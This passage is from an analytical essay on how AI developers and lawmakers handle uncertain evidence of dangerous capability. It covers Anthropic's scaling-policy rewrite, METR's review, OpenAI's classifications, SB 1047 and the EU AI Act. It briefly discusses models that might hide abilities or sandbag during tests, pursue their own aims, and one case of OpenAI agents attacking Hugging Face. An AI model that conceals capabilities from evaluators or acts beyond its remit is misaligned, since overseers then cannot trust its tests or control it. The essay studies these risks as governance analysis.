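| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely with improvements | 3 |
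| Already possible | 2 |

Some of the five who answered "likely" or "already possible" had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It counted the final result as zero out of 16. It had set no limit in advance this time.

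Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, but it placed the model in a "gray zone" and described the case for that judgment as "more tenuous than for any previous model". It expected models in the near future to cross the threshold. Under the policy, a company that couldn't show that a model was below the threshold had to treat it as above. Anthropic claimed to have narrowly met this standard, but it still published the sabotage report, the main requirement for a model above the threshold.

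That was a sensible way to handle doubt, but if Anthropic had formally treated Opus 4.6 as above the threshold, it would also have had to show that the model was well below the next one, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Crossing that next threshold would have required security against theft by governments, which the company didn't have.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the evaluation software and analyse the results, under time pressure. It didn't think this was a significant risk, because it had found no sign of dangerous aims in the model. That argument depends on other evidence about the same model and will become harder to make as models do more of the evaluators' work.

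### What METR found in the survey

Anthropic used the same survey in its first Risk Report, a new kind of document covering all its released models. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this.

The most serious flaw was that the lowest probability a participant could choose was "<50%". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, the survey would have returned the same result, zero out of 16. By the cost rule for certification, someone who accepts a probability of danger of up to 50% treats a false pass and a false failure as equally bad. METR suggested adding a "very unlikely" option for probabilities under 1%, which would correspond to treating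 a false pass as about 100 times as bad as a false failure.

METR found other features that could have pushed the answers down. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and a table containing the key question was labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with respondents whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, though it read only summaries. One of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was 15 out of 16 and one unknown.

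METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its measurements of the model and the absence of any credible report of automated research after months of public use. Neither that record of public use nor METR's review existed on the day of release. A certifier can get this kind of evidence only after taking the risk of releasing the model. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, although it requested no redactions.

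### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the earlier policy, Anthropic assessed whether each model was far enough below each threshold. It now assesses how much risk its models pose overall and whether their benefits justify that risk, and it presents its conclusions in a Risk Report every three to six months.

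| | Before February 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | The model counts as above the threshold | The AI research threshold applies once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it |
| Safeguards | A fixed level for each threshold | Company plans, public goals and a "strong argument" recommended to the whole industry |
| Duty to stop | If the required safeguards or equivalent temporary ones are missing | Only under certain conditions concerning competitors |
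| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case leans heavily on the risk from rivals' models |

As the first row shows, Anthropic's new policy reverses the burden of proof for automated AI research. Doubt used to count against the model, but now the threshold has no effect until Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed it. The new policy keeps the old burden in its recommendation that every leading developer make a strong argument for safety, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following that recommendation unilaterally.

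The new duty to delay also depends on evidence that will be hard to get. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and it can't yet match them. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, Anthropic has no duty to delay, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether either condition is met. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

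Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. First, pre-set capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. It placed biology in a "zone of ambiguity" between strong evidence of low risk and strong evidence of high risk. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

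### For and against the new policy

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and argues that getting one company to pause alone was never a goal. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent harm but clearly enough to persuade governments. Nine months after Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped in such a situation would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

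He also writes that, under the old rule, the next level of safeguards seemed out of reach without a pause that might last years, and he felt that this put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a high threshold, since doing so would have triggered very costly measures or a pause. As a result, the public could have got a misleading picture of the risk.

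This is a good argument against the old rule as Anthropic ran it, but it doesn't show that the presumption of danger was wrong. If the people who assess the risk also bear the consequences of a bad result, any rule that makes those consequences severe will put pressure on them. The new policy reduces the pressure by making the consequences less severe. Another remedy is to let someone else judge the evidence, and the new policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

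Karnofsky expected critics to object that Anthropic had given up its hard commitments. He accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but argues that binding promises can force a company into actions that no longer make sense. He is also right that the old policy always allowed revision, but a presumption that the company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome protects the public much less than its wording suggests. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so Opus 4.6 probably didn't cause it. Still, Anthropic removed the rule just as its own models were making it hard to satisfy.

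### Has AI research doubled its pace?

A model reaches the rewritten threshold for AI research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the progress itself, and in April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it meant the progress.

There is a large difference between doubling researchers' productivity and doubling progress, because researchers may also be waiting for computing power or for long experiments to finish. In both surveys the median employee already estimated a doubling of productivity, so if that were the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain why Opus 4.5 and 4.6 hadn't reached it. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification with no significant effect on the substance.

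Anthropic's evidence fits the old threshold better than the new one. In July 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 5 had not reached the threshold, and said in its summary that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. METR had already objected to this kind of inference in its review. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up dramatically without any model replacing a researcher.

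METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which comes closer to testing the threshold. The estimate's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes the threshold of two, so a certifier would pass the models only if it presumed they were safe.

The measurement doesn't match the definition exactly either. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, so the part that counts may be smaller than 1.9. But it compared the new pace with the period just before October 2025, when progress was probably already faster than the 2018 to 2024 average, so the total speed-up over that average would probably be larger. This kind of measurement also comes late, because the speed-up took a year of faster progress to detect, while Anthropic has to judge each model before relying on it.

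### OpenAI's classifications for hacking

OpenAI sorts models by risk in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. In the 2025 version, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had launched at that level, and the company described the rating as a precaution. As Anthropic had done with Opus 4, OpenAI chose the stricter rating because of uncertainty and still released the model, with extra safeguards.

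On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It halted internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls and paused some training. On 1 September it declared the model Critical, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. It limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

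The precaution was probably right, since Astra later solved AISI's hardest simulated network, even if a configuration error helped it. OpenAI also had reason to be careful regardless of any test score, because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

The highest rating changed who could use which features but didn't prevent release. It also moved the burden of proof from the model's capabilities to its safeguards. OpenAI now has to show that people can't get round the refusals. This is again a claim about an upper bound, and supporting it takes thousands of prompts if harmful answers are rare. Anthropic's earlier policy had the same gap. It called for tests showing that attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help past the safeguards but, according to a footnote, set no pass-fail criterion.

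### Extra safeguards and full stops

Both companies seem to find it easy to treat "cannot rule out" as "above" when the result is extra safeguards, and much harder when it is a stop. The cases mostly fit:

| Model and capability | State of the evidence | Consequence of "above" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, weapons help for novices | Could not rule out | Filters and better security | Treated as above |
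| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in hacking | Precautionary | Extra safeguards | Treated as above |
| Opus 4.6, automated junior researcher | "Gray zone" | A written report, then tests against a much costlier threshold | Judged below, report written anyway |
| Mythos 5.1, novel weapons | Below, "with some uncertainty" | Existing protections extended to more uses | Judged below |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in hacking | Could not rule out, then declared | Controls during development, restricted release | Treated as above |

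Astra is partly a counterexample, because OpenAI did stop some work over doubt alone, though the stop was short and OpenAI chose its scope. Mythos 5.1 doesn't fit well either. Above that threshold, the 2026 policy asks for little more than wider use of existing protections, so treating the model as above it would have been a fairly small burden. Anthropic still treated the model as below the threshold despite the doubt. The policy rewrite had changed the default for uncertain cases as well as the burden of treating a model as above the threshold.

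The pattern could also have an innocent explanation. The thresholds with the most burdensome consequences are the highest ones, so models are more likely to be truly below them. METR, for instance, agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6. Five cases that the companies chose to publish are not enough evidence to distinguish this explanation from reluctance to stop.

It can be reasonable to demand more evidence before a stop than before adding a filter. Suppose that passing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 units, unnecessary safeguards a loss of 10, and an unnecessary stop a loss of 200. If the alternative to passing the model is adding safeguards, the loss ratio is 100, so the certifier should accept at most a 1% probability of danger. If the alternative is a stop, the ratio is 5 and the limit is 17%.

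The calculation changes for a company that bears the whole loss from a stop but only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. Its loss ratio for safeguards is 10, so it would add them once the probability of danger exceeded 9%. Its ratio for a stop is 0.5, so it would stop only once the probability exceeded 67%. Such a company would presume danger when deciding whether to add safeguards and presume safety when deciding whether to stop, even if everyone there were honest about the evidence.

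## Two laws that ask developers to show a model is not dangerous

Anthropic could drop its presumption of danger for automated AI research because the policy was its own, but a company can't rewrite a law. In 2024 California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1047, that at first treated very large models as potentially dangerous until their developers certified otherwise. Legislators removed the certification provision before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar presumption, which has applied since August 2025.

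### California's sworn safety certificate

The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as many as the most advanced models of the time had used. It also covered models likely to perform as well as those above the threshold.

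The bill defined its danger threshold by the harm a model could do. A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and if this would be significantly harder without such a model. The definition also covered damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own, and capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further to bring them out.

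Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. The developer then had to certify the basis for its conclusion to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury.

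A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model, but it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and certify its compliance every year. It was barred from training or releasing the model only if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. The developer therefore bore the burden of proof, but failing to meet it usually meant taking extra precautions, much as it did for Anthropic when the company couldn't show that Opus 4 was below the danger threshold.

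A developer could clear a model before training if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark of general performance than either an already cleared model or a smaller model that obviously lacked hazardous capabilities. Developers could not use a chain of comparisons to clear stronger and stronger models, because each model had to score lower than the one it was compared with. The test was also strict. With ten benchmarks whose measurement errors are independent, a model exactly as good as the reference model would score lower on all ten about once in 1,000 times, and a model truly weaker by one standard error on each would do so only 18% of the time. But general benchmarks don't measure hazardous capabilities, so a model trained heavily on virology could score lower on all of them and still be of more help with a pathogen.

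Otherwise, the developer could train the model under the precautions, test it and clear it afterwards. It had to write down which results would suffice, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and explain how it allowed for further training and for the safety margin. The bill left the number of attempts, the confidence level and the size of the margin to the developer.

The developer couldn't rely on a determination that overlooked a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A weakness was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised testing body, had already identified it, so developers had to keep up with known problems but weren't responsible for flaws nobody had noticed.

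### Objections to the certificate

Trade groups argued that nobody could certify a model that didn't exist yet. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22" because a developer has to train a model to test it but, as the Chamber read the bill, could not train it before certifying it. Chamber of Progress objected in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would have to certify safety before they began testing.

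This was a misreading, since developers could train without a certificate if they took the precautions. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that only about three organisations would have to take them. Everyone else could argue that their model was weaker than an existing one and claim the exemption immediately.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* made a better argument, that few if any models would qualify, partly because a capability counted even if it emerged only after further training by experts. That is probably right for leading models, since Anthropic tested Opus 4 against a much less demanding standard and still couldn't clear it. But the certificate was meant to be unavailable to models that may be dangerous. The rule would have been unfair only if harmless models couldn't qualify either, and many of those could have qualified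 easily through the comparison with weaker models.

In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, a critic named Lengerich also complained about perjury, arguing that it suits statements about the past and that nobody can prove a forecast about a general-purpose technology. But perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong would not have been a crime. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists opponents' account of perjury among the false claims about the bill, along with the claim that developers had to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use would cause a catastrophe.

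Evaluators cannot show that a model's success rate is zero, but they can show that it is below a stated limit. "You can't prove a negative" is therefore a good objection to a law that demands certainty, but a poor one if the law demands only an upper bound. SB 1047 did not clearly demand either, so a developer whose model had failed at a harmful task in all 29 attempts could not have known whether that result "reasonably" excluded the capability.

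Critics also worried about small developers. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* warned that even small teams might have to hire an auditor to check compliance with an ambiguous standard. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* expected growing budgets to bring harmless open models within the bill's scope. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) replied that the bill covered only models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, a limit that legislators had added by June. As computing gets cheaper, this limit exempts larger training runs. The committee saw this as the risk, and noted that legislators might have to lower the limit if cheaper models proved dangerous.

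### From the model's capabilities to the developer's conduct

Legislators changed the clause four times in six months:

| Version | Standard | What it applied to | What backed it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | The model's capabilities | Certificate under penalty of perjury |
| April | The same, but optional | The model's capabilities | The same, with protection for honest errors |
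| Early June | "Reasonable assurance" | The model's capabilities | The same |
| Committee version, June | "Reasonable assurance" | The developer's safety protocol | Yearly certification, and outside auditors from 2028 |
| August, as passed | "Reasonable care" | The developer's conduct | Signed yearly statement, outside auditors from 2026, civil suits |

In April the bill became the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the determination became an optional "limited duty exemption". A developer that claimed the exemption in error but in good faith was safe from penalties if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had taken the precautions. Thirty days is short for discovering such an error, since the results of the laboratory trial of novices with AI came out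 six months after its last session.

In early June the California Legislature changed the standard to "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. It added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The change addressed the complaint about proving a negative, but it did not specify what level of confidence short of certainty would be enough.

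The same amendment changed the baseline for measuring uplift. A capability was now hazardous if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a non-exempt model, so the baseline included help from exempt models. If each of three successive models made an attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the one before, and each qualified for the exemption because a 1.5-fold increase didn't count as significant, the total uplift would be about 3.4-fold.

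Two weeks later the Assembly committee removed the exemption. It accepted the Chamber's catch-22 argument and added that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that assumed all models above a certain size were risky. Wiener agreed, according to a CalMatters transcript. Developers could no longer avoid the bill's duties by showing that their models were below the danger threshold. Those well behind the leaders lost the most, because they could have qualified for the exemption by pointing to a stronger model.

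In August, amendments to SB 1047 replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", according to the campaign site's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the perjury penalty had been removed. The text that the California Legislature passed at the end of the month required a developer to assess whether its model could cause catastrophic harm and to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. The developer's yearly statement had to describe the harms the model might cause and the risk that its precautions would fail, and the developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

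A court would have judged whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill listed four considerations, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The comparison could have worked against safety, because if every developer stopped at ten attempts, ten would look reasonable. But American courts don't have to accept such a custom. In 1932, a court held the owner of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugboats had them.

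The change also moved the burden of proof. At first, a developer with inconclusive tests couldn't claim the determination. The plaintiff in a civil suit normally has to prove its case, so after the change the state would have had to show that the developer had been careless, and inconclusive evidence would have favoured the developer.

Reasonable care can still be a demanding standard. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. His rule closely resembles the cost rule for certifying a model. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $500 million harm, Hand's rule requires it once the probability of that harm exceeds 0.2%. Courts seldom put numbers into the rule.

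The fines in the bill would have provided a much weaker incentive. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million. A developer that considered only the fine would pay for the precaution only if it thought it had at least a 10% chance of being fined. Courts could also have awarded damages, but a company can't pay more than it has.

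### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of using computing power as a trigger, and it applies equally to the benchmark comparison in the first version. It doesn't address whether developers of models above the trigger should have to prove anything.

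Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that build very large models and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a report on each model they release. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

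California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or making false statements about risk, but not for choosing a lax framework. Anthropic could therefore reverse its burden of proof in February 2026 without breaking this law, which requires developers to publish any changed framework with their reasons for the change. The legislature also protected employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, which may bring some misleading test reports to light.

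New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped the ban after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. It largely follows SB 53, and both laws let the developer decide how much proof is enough.

### The EU's presumption above 10^25 operations

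The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

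Under Article 52, a developer notifying the Commission of a model can include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, the model stays classified as one with systemic risk.

Under the EU rule, the burden of proof therefore lies with the developer, and inconclusive evidence leads to extra duties, as in the first version of SB 1047. The main difference is that a public authority weighs the evidence, whereas a Californian developer would have cleared its own model. The EU rule also has the timing problem that trade groups wrongly saw as fatal in California. A developer often knows before training that its model will cross the limit, so it may have to argue from forecasts of the model's abilities.

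The developer has to rebut a claim that depends partly on how its model compares with others. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer might therefore escape the class because competitors have released more capable models, even if its own model could still help a novice make a pathogen.

No developer appears to have published a rebuttal, and the Commission doesn't seem to have announced a decision on one. This is probably because the leading developers can't plausibly claim that their models are less capable than the most advanced ones, and they already do much of what the extra duties require. The first rebuttal is more likely to come from a developer that uses a lot of computing power for a narrow purpose. Until then, it is unclear how much evidence the Commission considers sufficient.

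Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test models itself. Article 92 allows this when a developer's documents are not enough to check its compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. This lets the EU check elicitation, which it can't do from a developer's own report. But an official who runs 100 attempts with no harmful result still has to decide whether an upper bound of 3% on the rate of harmful results is low enough, because the Act sets no limit.

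### Acceptance criteria in the Code of Practice

Developers can show they meet the EU's extra duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter comes closer to a certification rule than any other official text. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for uncertainty about how much the model might improve after the assessment, how far the tests might have understated its abilities, and how well the safeguards will hold up. The signatory may continue developing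 or offering the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

That last condition presumes danger, since a developer that can't reach a conclusion is not allowed to go ahead. It may conflict with Anthropic's present policy, which no longer presumes danger from automated research. The Code lists loss of control over AI as a risk that signatories must assess, and faster automated research could add to that risk. If so, Anthropic may still have to show in Europe that a risk from automated research is acceptable.

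The Code lets each signatory choose the numbers. It mentions sample size, statistical significance and power as features of a sound test but sets no level for any of them. A developer could set its tier at a 10% success rate and its margin at half of that, which would require 59 attempts without a success at 95% confidence. Another could set its tier at 20% without a numerical margin and stop after 14. Both could claim to comply unless the Commission rejected the second developer's reasons.

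The Code also lets developers do less for a model that is similarly safe to one they have already assessed in full. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. This brings back the comparison in SB 1047 but allows ties, so scores could in principle rise by a negligible margin with each new model.

### Words where a number could be

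None of these texts names a confidence level, and they differ in who judges the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive:

| Standard | Where it appears | Who judges | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | SB 1047, early June 2024 | The developer, under penalty of perjury | The developer |
| Reasonable care | SB 1047 as passed | A court | The state |
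| Sufficiently substantiated arguments | AI Act, Article 52 | The Commission | The developer |
| Appropriate safety margin | Code of Practice | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | The developer |

US nuclear law also uses the phrase "reasonable assurance". In 2009, in a dispute over the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held that the phrase does not mean 95% confidence or any other percentage. The Commission relies instead on technical judgement and compliance with its rules. This works tolerably well for reactors because those rules are detailed and contain many numerical limits, but AI law has no such rules.

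The missing danger threshold matters more than the missing confidence level. If one official reads "reasonable assurance" as 90% confidence and another as 99%, a developer ruling out a 10% success rate needs 22 attempts without a success under the first reading and 44 under the second. But if they disagree on whether the limit is 10% or 0.1%, the number of attempts needed changes about a hundredfold. SB 1047 stated its threshold in casualties and dollars, and no one has a formula that converts $500 million of damage into a success rate on a test.

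Vague standards have some advantages. Legislators can't foresee which tests will matter in five years, and if a statute fixed the number of attempts, developers would be tempted to meet it with easy tasks. A general phrase can also become stricter as evaluators learn more. These are reasons to keep numbers out of the statute, but a regulator could still publish numbers and revise them every year.

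### Levy and Perl's proposal

Levy and Perl want a public authority to fix the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. They compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. The developer would then have to show that the upper bound on its system's failure rate is no higher than the authority's limit. Because the authority would announce the limit and the conditions in advance, others could repeat the test and confirm or overturn the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after every material update.

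They would measure the failure rate with a method called RoMA, which was designed for image recognition and similar systems. It takes an input, such as a photo of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies, for example with glare or noise. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the curve's tail gives the probability that the network will choose a wrong answer. A second program repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds an allowance for sampling error.

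Reading the probability from the tail makes it possible to estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the assumed curve fits. When a language model faces random typing errors, its scores often don't fit such a curve, and Levy and Perl accept that no formal certificate is then possible. They point to a check in which the estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The second estimate was too favourable by 0.1 percentage points, which hardly matters for a 10% limit but is a million times the one-in-a-billion limit in their main example, a car's emergency braking system.

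The allowance for sampling error is also very cautious because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes almost no assumptions about the data. With a 10% limit and 95% confidence, it would require 150 clean attempts, where the exact formula needs 29. With a limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, it would require about 2.3 × 10^18 samples, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million samples a second. The braking example therefore illustrates the procedure, but nobody could carry it out with that limit.

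RoMA's most important limitation for dangerous capabilities is that it doesn't cover deliberate attack. It estimates how often random disturbances cause an error, just as aviation engineers treat failures as chance events. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon tries prompts until one works. A model could meet even a very strict limit on its error rate and still fail every time for an attacker who knew which rare inputs defeat it.

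Levy and Perl's way of dividing up the permitted risk fails for the same reason. For the braking system, they weight each kind of failure by how often a car meets the conditions that cause it, so a higher failure rate is allowed under rare conditions. Attackers would seek out the condition with the highest permitted failure rate rather than meet conditions by chance.

The first step of the proposal doesn't depend on RoMA, so a regulator could keep it and replace the second step with a capability test. The regulator would have to publish the harmful tasks, or at least describe them if the details are sensitive, along with the highest acceptable success rate, the confidence level and the minimum elicitation effort. A developer could then plan its tests before training ends, and critics could argue about the limit instead of the meaning of "reasonable". Levy and Perl note that no major jurisdiction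 has started the public deliberation needed to choose such numbers.

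## Who must prove what before halted training resumes

A developer that halts training because it can't rule out danger has to decide later whether to resume. The evidence is usually still incomplete, so the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. If critics have to show that the next run is dangerous, training resumes when they can't, whereas if the developer has to show that the run is safe, the halt continues until it does, possibly permanently.

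### Why developers might bear the burden

In 2023 some people who worked on evaluations assumed that a company could release a model unless testers found something wrong with it. Opponents wanted developers to show that their models were safe, partly because a catastrophe could be permanent, while an unnecessary halt delays the benefits by some years. Under the cost rule for certification, this difference calls for a demanding standard of proof, but it doesn't settle who bears the burden.

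Opponents also argued that tests are weak. Nobody knows whether dangerous abilities or hidden aims will show up early enough for evaluators to catch them. A weak test gives mostly inconclusive results, so the outcome usually depends on the default.

The best practical argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have more money, staff and access to the model than any outside tester. They can produce evidence most easily, and they know which elicitation methods work. However, a developer also controls what outsiders see, so reviewers need enough access to check its claims.

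*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators list categories of risk, set an acceptable level for each, and require developers to show that their activities keep the risk below that level. The paper's illustrative levels are 1 in 100,000 for a major security crisis caused by AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The precedent is nuclear regulation, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

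If a regulator treated 1 in 100,000 as the highest acceptable probability that a model is dangerous, the cost rule would imply a loss ratio of about 100,000. But the paper's levels have no time period, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is very different from the same risk per model. Testing alone can't establish a probability that low either. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 attempts without a success to show that even the success rate per attempt is below that level, and a success rate is not the probability of a catastrophe. Reactor engineers can estimate their risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have nothing comparable.

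*Affirmative safety* therefore also calls for evidence about a model's inner workings and how the developer trained it. In one suggested test, developers would get perhaps 100 models that behave identically on certain inputs and have to find the deceptive ones by inspecting their internal reasoning. This would provide a positive control for sandbagging, which ordinary capability tests lack. The paper acknowledges that research on models' inner workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

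### Whether any developer could meet it

Evaluators can show that a model's success rate is below a stated limit, so the usual objection that nobody can prove a negative was a poor argument in the debate over SB 1047. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise a harder problem in *Declare and Justify*. They argue that this result holds only if evaluators have brought out everything the model can do. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI.

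*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, also by Barnett and Thiergart, gives an example in which GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases on its first attempt and in all of them when it could try repeatedly. A safety margin that allowed for a doubling of the success rate would have been far too small. The 5% was a sound lower bound on what the model could do, but not an upper bound, because better tools could raise the success rate.

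The problem is less severe for misuse than for models acting on their own. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at eliciting the capability. A developer can arrange this by letting evaluators test and further train a version without safety training, while the public reaches the model only through a monitored service. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights. But a model pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no person has managed to elicit, and might hide them during tests. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming that evaluators have found all such abilities.

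*Declare and Justify* proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. Three of these assumptions concern the existing model: that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Seven more concern the next model, including that warning signs will appear before the danger does and that evaluators test often enough to see them. A decision to resume training depends on these seven, because the run will produce a model that nobody has tested. The paper argues that development should stop if experts do not judge the assumptions to hold "with very high probability".

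Barnett and Thiergart also think that several of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so their rule would stop the training of the most capable models now. Critics of putting the burden of proof on developers argue more generally that a duty to prove safety makes sense when people already know that some designs are safe and the rule separates those from the rest. They say the duty amounts to a ban if nobody knows what a safe design looks like.

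If the critics are right that requiring proof amounts to a ban, supporters have two honest replies. They can ask for evidence instead of proof, by naming a limit and a confidence level that a harmless model could reach. Or they can accept that the requirement is a ban, which some people do want until the science improves. A ban may be justified if the loss ratio is high enough, but its supporters should defend it as a ban, because a company that believes it can pass will spend its effort on tests that can't succeed.

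### Delay and competition

Anyone who compares AI regulation to drug approval also has to accept the FDA critics' point that people die when a safe and effective drug is held back for years. In AI, delay may do the most harm to defence. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to protect against other AI, for example by securing critical computer systems. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

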